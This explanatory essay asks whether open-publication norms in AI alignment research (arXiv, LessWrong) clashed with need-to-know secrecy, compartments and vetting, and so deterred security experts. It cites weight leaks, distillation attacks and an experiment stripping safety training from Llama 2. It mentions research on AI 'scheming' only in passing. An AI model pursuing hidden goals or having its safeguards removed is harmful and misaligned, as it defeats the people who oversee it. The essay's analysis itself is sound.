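# Open Publication and Need-to-Know Secrecy in AI Alignment Research

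## The communities, their secrets and the claim at issue

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act on the goals people intend for them. Most alignment researchers post preprints (papers made public before they pass peer review) and argue on internet forums. In both, they follow a norm of open publication, which means releasing results to everyone unless there is a specific reason to hold them back.

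Much security work relies on secrecy rather than open publication. People who guard secrets professionally follow a need-to-know rule, under which a person receives information only if their task requires it, however trusted they are. They divide the information into compartments, each open only to a named group, so that one leak exposes only part of it. They also expect vetting, a check of a person's background, contacts and vulnerabilities before granting access.

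Alignment research has been short of security experts. Zabel and Muehlhauser, staff members of the funder Open Philanthropy, described the shortage in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) and expected it to last (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). One explanation is that the two communities' habits conflict, which unintentionally kept security experts away. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the field had to protect and when, and on what "kept away" means.

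### The people who formed the field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit now in Berkeley, in 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research back to his work, and credits his writings on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing in many of today's prominent researchers. In 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. The rationalist community grew up around it and a few neighbouring blogs. Its members study their own cognitive biases and try to reach true beliefs through argument, mostly in public. Some alignment researchers post their findings on LessWrong first.

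Much of the money for alignment research came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. Government science agencies showed little interest in the work. Since January 2024, the best-known funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer. A small circle of like-minded donors pays for much of the training of new researchers, so expertise they do not think to fund has few other ways into the field.

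Machine learning researchers arrived later, through more ordinary academic channels. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists the landmarks: a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 on safe and beneficial AI, the opening of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley in August 2016, and the Asilomar conference of January 2017, whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. It named five problems: unwanted side effects, reward hacking (a system that earns a high score without doing the task), oversight that still works as systems outgrow humans' ability to check them, safe exploration, and robustness when the world differs from the training data. DeepMind and OpenAI hired people to work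 on questions like these and, until about 2022, left them fairly free to publish.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that these overlapping groups merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. Their example, which mentions no background check, is an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, picks a career from the discussions there, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers online in their spare time.

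A community that publishes its documents openly can still be hard for outsiders to join. Transformer describes researchers in London and the Bay Area who live together, date one another and prefer to work with people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told the magazine that when a stranger applies, "now I have to vet you". Altair presumably meant checking whether the stranger is good at the work, which is different from checking whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited them.

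### What security expertise means

Security expertise is skill in protecting systems, information and people against deliberate attackers. Adversarial robustness is a separate subject, the study of whether a model keeps behaving properly when someone gives it inputs designed to make it fail. A researcher can be an expert in it without knowing how to secure an office network.

Zabel and Muehlhauser give a fair picture of a security expert's job. The expert works out who would attack an organisation, how capable they are and what they would want, then ranks the possible defences, estimates how much risk they can remove, and installs, maintains and audits them. The risk estimate also matters to researchers, because a group that knows it cannot keep a certain kind of result secret may decide not to look for it.

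They also list uses within research. Some alignment researchers want to apply the "security mindset", the professional habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, to their own problems. Others want cryptographic methods that would let one AI project prove to another how it is using its computing power. A cryptographer could develop these methods in public without ever holding a secret. So the argument about clashing norms applies mainly to protective work, where people handle information that others must not see.

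### What there was to steal

Some of what an alignment group might need to protect, such as credentials (passwords and access keys), is common to any organisation with a network. Credentials are worth stealing mostly because they give access to everything else. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how AI developers lose secrets. The experts judged that even the weakest class of attacker, one person with some professional skill, several days and up to $1,000, could exploit exposed credentials.

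Details of vulnerabilities are an equally old target of secrecy. A list of a system's weak points, written to help fix them, also helps an attacker, and Zabel and Muehlhauser were wary of hiring someone who would end up with that kind of knowledge. AI models later brought new weaknesses, such as safety training that can be removed. In 2023 Jeffrey Ladish, who had helped build Anthropic's information security team, worked with junior researchers to strip the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 for a couple of hundred dollars. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that the papers gave few details of their methods, partly on purpose, and that this caution seemed unnecessary once other groups had shown their own methods.

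Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, took longer to become valuable. Less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics chips was enough to train a language model, so a competent rival had little reason to steal one. By 2024, the reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights because a thief who obtains them avoids all of that expense. Running the model then takes only some computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Ladish contrasts this with the stolen plans for the F-35 fighter, from which China learned a good deal but could not simply produce an aircraft.

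The first famous leak of model weights came after Meta gave its original Llama to researchers on request in early 2023. Within a couple of weeks, somebody had put the file where anyone could download it. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, "arguably two", and cites the Llama case alongside a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

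Ladish thinks source code may matter more than weights for catastrophic risk, since a thief with the code can train a more powerful model and choose not to be careful. Code is also a far smaller file, and far more employees need to read and edit it. But Filan pointed out that code is little use without the computing power to train a model, whereas weights are the product of training already done.

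Secrets about infrastructure were being stolen by 2022. Between about May of that year and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole more than two thousand pages on the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on charges of AI-related economic espionage.

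Algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train or run models better, are the hardest asset to put a date on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights let a thief use one model, while an insight helps its new owner build successive generations of models, given enough chips and engineers. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. An insight can also be short enough to say aloud. Participants in the study's workshop thought an insight like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

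For years the inventors published their insights, so nobody had to steal them. Google described the transformer in 2017. In the same year Paul Christiano and five co-authors described the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an adversary who had obtained that technique before it was published could have improved every language model it later trained. Christiano is an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, so at least one of the most valuable insights on record came from the alignment field rather than a separate commercial department. Insights became worth stealing on a large scale when companies began to keep them secret, which the publication Transformer dates to around 2022.

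Distillation, the newest way to take capabilities from another developer's model, requires no break-in because a developer trains its own model on the other model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had used this method to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

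All these dates come from losses that somebody noticed, and Ladish points out that a company that believes no state has hacked it may just be unable to tell, but the rough order is still informative. An alignment researcher in 2012 probably had very little besides passwords that a foreign intelligence service would have wanted, so the lack of security experts then is less surprising than the same lack in 2024. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser argued mainly from attacks they expected.

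### Four ways to lack an expertise

A field can be without a given kind of expert for quite different reasons.

- Someone decides to exclude them. The moderators of the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, hold that working on alignment professionally is not enough to earn membership.
- Their subject falls outside the scope that the field has set for itself. None of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is information security.
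- The field's norms deter them. Ladish gives an example with the roles reversed, of star AI researchers who would probably refuse to move to the desert and work in a very secure facility.
- The field looks for them and does not get them. Open Philanthropy began searching for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and had found nobody when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote.

Each of these leaves different evidence. A decision leaves an identifiable rule or refusal, a narrow scope shows up in research agendas, and a failed search leaves a vacancy. Deterrence is the hardest to document, because a security engineer who reads a forum for an afternoon and then returns to a job in banking leaves no record.

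Effective altruism's main career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, began recommending information security work as a priority in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023). The timing could reflect the movement's earlier indifference to security or slow recruitment. Slow recruitment seems more likely, because the organisation's staff were already considering research into the path in 2019.

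### The claim as four premises

The claim that clashing norms kept security expertise out of alignment research, without anyone's having decided it, breaks down as follows:

1. The communities that formed alignment research prized openness.
2. Security work needed norms that were incompatible with that openness.
3. The incompatibility deterred security experts, or made those who came unwelcome.
4. Nobody decided to exclude them.

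The first premise, about what people valued, applies more to sharing documents than to open membership, because the social circle could be quite closed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes going further than past practice by turning the informal habit of sharing ideas on forums into mandatory public sharing of research artifacts. It argues that a close-knit group running on trust and reputation needs outsiders who can check its claims.

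The two norms are "incompatible" in the sense the second premise requires only if there is some piece of information that the same researcher must release under one norm and withhold under the other. A mere difference between the norms is not enough, since a research group can publish its theorems and keep its passwords secret without contradiction.

The third premise is the causal one, and it combines two accounts. In one, security experts look at the field and stay away. In the other, they join, propose restrictions, and find that colleagues resent them or ignore their advice. Either account is true only if some of these experts would otherwise have joined and stayed.

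The fourth premise is about intentions. It is equally true of a field that never thought about security and of one that searched for experts and failed, so it does not support the third premise. The first, second and fourth premises could all be true even if security experts stayed away for an unrelated reason, such as better pay elsewhere.

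## Why machine learning and the rationalist community publish by default

Most of the evidence that machine learning researchers value openness comes from what they post, mainly on a website called arXiv. A physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote the first version over a couple of afternoons in August 1991 so that a small group of colleagues could exchange drafts by email. Computer scientists got their own section in 1998, but for another decade they mostly posted papers on their personal web pages instead. They now submit more papers to arXiv each month than researchers in any other field.

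Machine learning researchers and rationalists might publish by default because they think knowledge should be free, or because everyone around them does. Their reason would affect how they responded to a security officer who asked them to withhold something.

### How arXiv works

An author uploads a paper, usually as source files in the typesetting language LaTeX, and arXiv's software turns the files into a readable document. First-time submitters also need an established author to endorse them, according to The Next Web. A volunteer moderator then makes what arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* calls "quick checks" of whether the paper is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. The moderator doesn't peer-review the paper or check it for security risks, so a sound and interesting paper about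 a dangerous technique would pass easily.

The wait between submission and announcement is short. Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted just before 2 p.m. New York time on a Monday appears at 8 p.m. the same day, and subscribers get an email about it overnight. A paper that just misses the Thursday or Friday deadline waits a little over three days. The author can delete the paper until it is announced, but after that it "cannot be completely removed", according to *Withdrawing an article*.

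An author can withdraw a paper from arXiv, but this only adds a new version with no download link and a public note giving the reason. Anyone can still download the earlier versions from the paper's history. arXiv explains in *Submission Version Availability* that old versions help reviewers and help settle who had an idea first. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built a data set of more than 14,000 withdrawals, with reasons ranging from critical errors to policy violations.

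Suppose an alignment researcher posts a training method on arXiv and realises the next day that it would help someone build a dangerous system. If they withdraw the paper, readers can still reach the method in a couple of clicks, along with a note about why publishing it was a mistake. They cannot easily keep the note vague, because arXiv asks for a specific reason.

Persuading arXiv to delete the files would not help much. arXiv offers its papers for bulk download, and the Internet Archive has mirrored decades of them. Authors also grant arXiv a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" licence to distribute their work. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, call this "effective immutability", meaning that arXiv could delete things, but in practice authors can do little to get anything back.

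People who guard information can cut off access after a mistake by changing a leaked password or closing a shared link, but they cannot make readers forget a published idea. The only reliable place to stop a dangerous paper is therefore inside the research group, before anyone uploads it, and arXiv has no staff there.

In October 2026 arXiv began limiting each author to two new papers a month because it was receiving so many submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools had made papers much quicker to write. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

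Some advocates of open science objected even to this limit. Avasthi (2026) argues that how much science enters the record each month should depend on how much is being done, but now depends on how much spare time volunteer moderators have. The limit would not stop a dangerous paper from an author who posts once a year.

### How many papers go up, and when

Sutton and Gong (2017), in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, found that about 1% of papers published at selective computer science conferences in 2007 were on arXiv, compared with 23% of those from 2017. They searched arXiv for the 82,427 papers published at 63 of the most selective conferences from 2007 to 2017, and counted a match only if the title was identical and there was some overlap in the authors' names. All 25 matches they checked by hand were correct, and they estimated that the method caught 94% of the papers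 that were on arXiv.

Machine learning researchers posted their papers online far more often than researchers in most other areas. At ICML, one of the field's main conferences, authors had posted 65% of the 427 papers accepted in 2017, including 48% that they posted before they knew whether the conference would accept them. When a field waits for peer review, a referee can object that a result is too dangerous to publish, but for nearly half of ICML's papers that year, the result would already have been public.

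Conference rules seem to have affected when researchers post preprints. ICML had allowed preprints for several years. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, required authors to declare any preprint when they submitted, and rejected papers without review if they didn't. Authors there posted 46% of the 2017 papers, but only 9% before acceptance. ACL later dropped a rule that kept authors from publicising their work shortly before submission. A PhD student in the field told Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, that people who used to wait for acceptance had since begun to post earlier. If that is typical, researchers' posting habits follow the rules quite closely.

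Sutton and Gong's figures are weak evidence that security researchers are more secretive. None of the three security conferences in the sample is among the 17 conferences with at least ten arXiv papers in 2017. But NIPS, the other machine learning conference in the sample, is missing too, probably because about a third of the conferences had not yet supplied data for that year. More seriously, the study leaves out the Cryptology ePrint Archive, the preprint server that cryptographers run for themselves, so a cryptographer who posted every paper there and none on arXiv would count as posting nothing.

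More recently, *TopVenues* (2026) found that 29% of 2,537 papers from the four top security conferences of 2024 and 2025 had a preprint in arXiv's cryptography and security section, typically about five months before the conference. That is well below ICML's share in 2017, but it is a minimum because it leaves out preprints on other servers. Some security conferences now put papers online as soon as they accept them, so authors need arXiv less. Security researchers probably use arXiv less than machine learning researchers, but neither count shows that they publish less.

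### What authors gain by posting

The best guide to motives is a small study by Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 15 people, mostly academics, working on AI, human-computer interaction or both. Nine called preprinting a norm of their community. One had a supervisor who preprinted everything, and another had picked up the practice from an adviser without ever discussing it. A third had an earlier adviser in biotechnology who would not allow a master's thesis on a preprint server, partly because preprinting was not customary in that field. Zhou and colleagues list practical motives, such as getting noticed among thousands of papers, getting hired, and escaping a peer review system that few people trust.

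Another reason is fear of being "scooped", when a rival publishes the same result first. arXiv dates every submission, which proves when a researcher posted a result. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz over the invention of calculus. A researcher who keeps a result secret has no public date for it, and the credit goes to whoever posts it first.

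Posting a preprint rarely prevents formal publication. Lin and colleagues traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 and found that 77% eventually appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, sometimes under a new title. In the meantime, the preprint collects citations. One of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees, who was about to start as an assistant professor, wanted papers out "somewhere" before annual reviews began so that citations could start to accumulate. Lin and colleagues cite studies that found that papers first posted as preprints received more citations, although authors may be quicker to post their best work. Journals also increasingly cite unvetted preprints, according to *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026).

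Early posting also speeds up other researchers' work. Sutton and Gong describe influential papers whose follow-up work was ready in time for the same conference session. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before they arrive. A single group that held back its results for six months would do quite well, because it could still read everyone else's. If every group did this, the whole field would lose the benefit of early posting.

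There is also a moral argument for preprints. They give researchers in small groups and poorer countries the latest results at the same time as everyone else. Those researchers would lose the most if leading groups began to circulate results privately.

Most of this is fairly good news for a security officer. Researchers who publish for credit will want something in exchange for holding work back, but an employer can offer them money or status within the organisation. AI companies already restrict what their staff publish, and researchers still go to work for them.

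Open review extends publication to rejected papers and referees' reviews. In 2009 the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun proposed that conferences make all submissions and reviews public. ICLR, a deep learning conference, adopted the idea, and its submissions grew from 67 in 2013 to 647 in 2017. Anyone can read the papers and their reviews on the website OpenReview. According to *PaperScorer* (2026), NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and COLM publish only the papers they accept. If ICML rejects a paper with a dangerous result, its authors can still keep the result private, provided they have not already posted it, whereas ICLR authors give up that choice when they submit.

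### The rationalist case for arguing in public

The rationalist community publishes because of its interest in bias, and careers have little to do with it. People defend what they already believe and rarely notice that they are doing it. Someone else may notice, but only if they can see the reasoning as well as the conclusion. So writers on LessWrong lay out their arguments step by step, often before they are sure of them, and readers point out any mistakes in the comments.

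The forums are also much faster than conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the quickest conference takes about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might think there is no time to write papers at all. Peer review has also lost some of its authority, and ICML has had to condemn reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviewing for them.

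People earn their reputation on the forums by posting. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must earn "significant trust" from its members, and the site's advice is to post a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. This system is fair to a talented student with no degree, but awkward for a security engineer whose best work belongs to a former client or a government agency, because the engineer would have nothing to show.

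Public argument catches errors only if people who disagree take part, and a post that anyone can read may still have mostly friendly readers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities do not publish in machine learning venues. One reason they gave him was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, ignore academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, worry that the researchers are a tight-knit group who already expect to find it. The publication Transformer reports all this from interviews and published complaints, so it is hard to say whether the forums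 catch fewer errors than referees do.

Need-to-know secrecy conflicts more sharply with the rationalist ideal than with machine learning's customs. A machine learning researcher who holds back a paper loses credit, which an employer can make up for. A rationalist who is told that something is dangerous, but not why, can't check whether the claim is true, and a salary doesn't make up for that. The ideal was not absolute, since MIRI, which came out of the rationalist community, made nondisclosure its default in 2018.

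### Papers, code, weights and reasoning

A research group can share its papers, code, model weights or reasoning, including doubts and failed attempts. A paper explains the idea, code saves outsiders from implementing it themselves, and weights give them a model that is ready to run. The value of reasoning is easier to miss, but a list of failed attempts could save a competitor months of experiments.

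Researchers who are open about one of these are often secretive about another. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether outsiders can check machine learning results, found public code for only about half the papers at five major conferences on machine learning and computer vision. An earlier count that checked only the papers' abstracts found code for 20%. By either count, a large share of authors in a field known for openness describe their method without releasing the code, so others have to rebuild it.

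Companies have also published some parts of their work and withheld others. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 in 2019 but initially withheld the weights of the largest version. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2 but did not release its training text.

LessWrong has a lot of reasoning but few papers. Another answer Krueger reported was that safety researchers did not know how to write a machine learning paper. Conference papers, in contrast, tend to leave out reasoning. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on early experiments with GPT-4, omitted some details about how often the model produced toxic text and about intellectual property. Readers found these details in comments accidentally left in the source files.

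Whether openness conflicts with security depends on what people are expected to publish. A norm of publishing papers does not oblige anyone to publish weights, which a thief would want most. It does put algorithmic insights at risk, because a good paper explains them as clearly as possible. A norm of publishing reasoning puts insights at greater risk, because it covers untested ideas whose value and danger nobody can yet judge.

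### What authors publish by accident

The comments in the GPT-4 paper were not unusual. arXiv publishes the source files of about 93% of its papers, along with anything else the author uploaded. LaTeX leaves comments out of the finished document, so co-authors use them to argue with each other and to store paragraphs they have cut. Anyone who downloads the source can read them.

In *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined the source files of all 2.7 million arXiv papers that had them, up to the end of 2025. They looked for unused files, comments, and metadata such as where a photograph was taken. They excluded anything that appeared in more than two papers, since it had probably come from a template, and still found such material in 88% of the papers.

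Most of the comments are dull. The researchers used a language model to classify them, and it flagged 7% as sensitive. From a sample they labelled by hand, they estimate that at least 3.6% actually are. But the collection is so large that even a small share of it can do harm. It included 265 access tokens for online services, four private cryptographic keys and 699 links to Google documents that anyone could edit. In 18 cases the researchers could reach survey data about study participants. They also found reminders in which authors admitted weaknesses that the published paper did not mention.

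Nobody seems to have been searching the source files for secrets. In May 2025 the researchers planted trap links in one of their own papers, some in the visible text and some only in the source. By the time they published their findings, visitors had followed only the visible links. But the test covered only one paper, and someone could have copied the files without following any links.

Papers in arXiv's security section held more hidden material than other computer science papers, and papers from top-ranked security conferences held more than those from the next rank down. Only 70 of 1,974 papers from security conferences had none. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for file length. They suggest that authors at the best conferences build more elaborate source files without paying more attention to their contents.

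The researchers then wrote to 2,660 authors whose files exposed something serious, and 112 completed a survey. Only 41% said they had already known that arXiv publishes source files and what that implies. About 9% said they had cleaned their files before submitting, but all of those submissions still had problems. Seven authors responded to the warning by uploading a cleaned version, unaware that the old one would stay available. The sample is small and includes only people who had made this mistake, so authors in general may be better informed. Still, these authors had not decided to share their private notes, which became public because they followed the usual submission procedure.

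This makes it harder to infer a community's values from what it posts. Security researchers presumably believe in guarding sensitive information, yet they leaked more of it than anyone else in computer science. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who posts every paper may have no strong views on openness. The claim that the founding communities prized openness is therefore better supported for the rationalists, who have argued for it, than for machine learning researchers, who would publish in much the same way because of custom and career incentives.

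Habits and beliefs also need different remedies. Better software can help an alignment researcher who leaves an unpublished training trick in a comment out of habit, and Pennekamp and colleagues released a free tool that strips out such material before upload. If the researcher instead believes the trick should be public, software won't help, and someone has to persuade them otherwise.

When security researchers did consider what to release, they decided item by item. Pennekamp and colleagues published their overall results and their cleaning tool. They scrambled the papers' identifiers and kept their analysis code private because it would have helped others find the same secrets. Two other teams studied arXiv's source files at about the same time. Pennekamp and colleagues note in their later paper on ethics that the three teams disagreed on whether to release their tools. arXiv was selective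 too. It leaves authors' stray passwords online, but it would not give the researchers the email addresses needed to warn them.

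## How need-to-know, compartments and vetting work

Governments also decide item by item what to keep secret, but they follow written rules on what becomes secret and who may see it. The United States' rules are the easiest to study because most of them are public. They bind only people who handle government secrets, so an alignment group that wants similar protection has to build its own version.

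### What officials can classify

An official classifies information by deciding that the government must protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official with written authority can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including weapons, intelligence sources, the weak points of important systems, and scientific matters related to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage disclosure would do. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

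These rules favor openness more than one might expect. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified. Officials who do classify something have to set a date for its release, usually no more than 25 years away. They may not classify something to hide a mistake or hold back a competitor, and they may not classify basic research unless it clearly relates to national security. Employees with access to a secret are supposed to challenge its classification if they think it is wrong, and their agency may not punish them for doing so.

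Most alignment research falls outside this system. If a nonprofit funds its own research and discovers a dangerous training method, the government neither owns nor controls the finding, so no official can classify it under this order. (Nuclear weapons data come under a separate law.) The nonprofit can use the same labels, but it has to enforce them through contracts and trade-secret law.

Officials can classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. This rule might be worth copying in alignment research, where a literature review that assembles scattered tricks for removing safety training could be more useful to an attacker than any of the papers it cites.

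### Why a clearance is not enough

A security clearance means that officials have found a person trustworthy enough to handle classified information up to a certain level, but it does not entitle the person to any particular secret. *Executive Order 12968* (1995) allows access only if officials have found the person eligible after a background investigation, the person has a demonstrated need-to-know, and the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a RAND guide for applicants, adds that an agency must sponsor the person for a job that requires access, so people cannot get a clearance on their own initiative.

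The 1995 order defines need-to-know as a determination, by someone authorised to hold the information, that another person requires that specific information to carry out or assist with an authorised government task. A clearance alone therefore doesn't give access to everything at its level. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who designs satellites, for example, has no right to Top Secret files about submarines.

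The colleague who holds the files has to enforce this by checking, before sharing anything, that the other person is eligible and has a need-to-know, and by challenging requests that seem poorly founded. Answering a colleague's question with "why do you need to know?" would seem rude in most university departments, but under need-to-know it is routine and implies no distrust.

Access also ends when the task that required it ends. Officials' judgement that someone no longer needs access is final, but a person they find ineligible can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

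### Compartments

Compartments restrict access further. The closest formal term in the Obama administration's order is "special access program", meaning a program that protects a specific class of information more strictly than its classification level normally requires. Unless the president authorises someone else, only six senior officials or their principal deputies can create one. They must keep the number of programs to an absolute minimum and the number of people in each reasonably small. Unless a statute requires the program, they must also find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it.

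Compartments can limit oversight as well as spying. For an extremely sensitive program, an agency head can decide that, within the government's oversight office for classified information, only the director has access. If that director misses a problem, nobody else in the office can catch it. Private groups can set up compartments too, as MIRI did for some of its research, but they have no equivalent of this office unless they create one.

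The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know what their own job required and nothing else. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

Groves reluctantly accepted an exception at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss problems across the whole laboratory, including at a regular colloquium, because the groups depended on one another's results. This in effect made the laboratory one large compartment. In return, the scientists lived behind a fence in a remote place, and censors read their mail.

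The laboratory designed a working bomb in little more than two years, but it failed to keep its work secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had arrived with the British mission, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Fuchs worked on implosion, the method of setting off that bomb, so he would have needed to know a good deal about it even if the laboratory had restricted discussion. Stricter compartments would probably have reduced what he could pass on without preventing the leak. Better vetting might have kept him out altogether.

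### Vetting, step by step

Walsh and colleagues divide US vetting into as many as six steps:

1. An agency makes a conditional job offer and, if the job requires a clearance, sponsors the applicant for one.
2. The applicant fills in a questionnaire and, for many jobs, gives fingerprints.
3. Staff carry out an initial screening, after which they may grant an interim clearance.
4. An investigator checks the applicant's answers against records and, where required, interviews the applicant.
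5. An adjudicator, who did not conduct the investigation, weighs the results and decides.
6. The government enrols those who pass in continuous vetting, which means that it keeps checking records for as long as they hold the job.

People who need a clearance fill out Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which the Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016) sets out in full. The official estimate for completing it is 150 minutes, which seems too low for anyone with relatives abroad. Officials approved a replacement in November 2023, as Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported, but they are introducing it slowly. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) states that agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026.

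Adjudicators judge the answers against 13 guidelines, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints with the reason for each. The guidelines on money, for example, explain why applicants must disclose bankruptcies, gambling problems, unpaid taxes and bills more than 120 days overdue. A person deep in debt is more likely to break the law for money. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, because it might be payment for espionage. Ordinary debt is not a problem in itself, and adjudicators are fairly forgiving of debts that began with a lost job or an illness if the applicant has dealt with them responsibly.

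Investigators ask about relationships mostly because a foreign government could threaten or bribe an applicant through someone they love. Applicants give details of their parents, siblings, children and in-laws. For relatives who are foreign citizens, they also report how often they are in touch and whether the relative has ties to a foreign government. Adjudicators also consider anyone who shares the applicant's home, whatever that person's citizenship, if the relationship could give a foreign power influence over the applicant. Walsh and colleagues warn that living with someone who uses illegal drugs, including marijuana, can count against an applicant. An investigator might ask alignment researchers who live together about quite a few housemates.

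Many researchers would spend the longest on the foreign contacts questions in the Office of Personnel Management's vetting form. Applicants must list any foreign national with whom they have had close or continuing contact in the past seven years, if they are bound by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". A regular co-author in Toronto or Beijing would probably qualify. Applicants must also report conferences outside the United States over the same period and explain any later contact with foreigners that resulted. They must report job offers from foreign nationals and advice they gave to foreign organisations. Together, these requirements could cover much of a successful machine learning researcher's ordinary career.

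Applicants must also report whether they have entered, or tried to enter, any computer system without authorisation in the past seven years. This is awkward for people from a hacking background, since a self-taught security expert may have learned the trade this way. The government promises not to use a truthful answer as evidence in a later criminal case, but an adjudicator can still consider it.

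Applicants usually do worse by lying about a problem than by admitting it. Under the guidelines, refusing to answer truthfully normally leads to rejection, and an embarrassing secret could be used to blackmail the applicant. Adjudicators have few automatic grounds for rejection and are supposed to consider the whole person. But they can look only for warning signs because, in the words of the guidelines, "there is no positive test for allegiance".

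An adjudicator who is in doubt about an applicant must deny the clearance. Classification follows the opposite rule, and an official who doubts that information needs protecting must leave it unclassified. The government tries to keep few secrets and to be strict about who learns them. An alignment group that copied only the strict limits on access would be much more secretive than the official rules intend.

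### The costs of vetting

Vetting is slow and can deter good candidates. The Performance Accountability Council reports that investigations for the highest-risk positions took an average of 82 days in the spring of 2026, even after a marked improvement. It also concedes that many otherwise qualified people have given up on government work rather than go through the process, though it gives no figure and is not writing about AI.

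Vetting continues after someone gets the job. Cleared contractors no longer face periodic reinvestigations, but they must submit an updated questionnaire every five years under a policy announced in May by DCSA (2026), the defence agency that handles many of these checks. Employees must also consent to searches of their financial and foreign travel records, in certain circumstances, while they have access and for three years afterwards.

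Vetting also creates records that are worth stealing. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-investigation records on about 22 million people. Most had applied for a position, but some were applicants' partners and housemates. The government had collected this information to find people whom an adversary could pressure. An intelligence service with the files could use them for the same purpose, by looking up who was in debt, who had a relative in a vulnerable position and who had been treated for a drug problem.

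Victims of the theft could not change their family history the way they could change a stolen password. A small alignment nonprofit that wanted to vet its staff thoroughly would have to store similar files, probably with a much smaller security budget than the US government's. It might do better to pay an outside firm to run the checks and store only the results itself, although the firm would then have the files.

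### An illustrative calculation

Sharing a secret with fewer people makes leaks less likely but mistakes harder to spot. The numbers here are invented to illustrate this trade-off.

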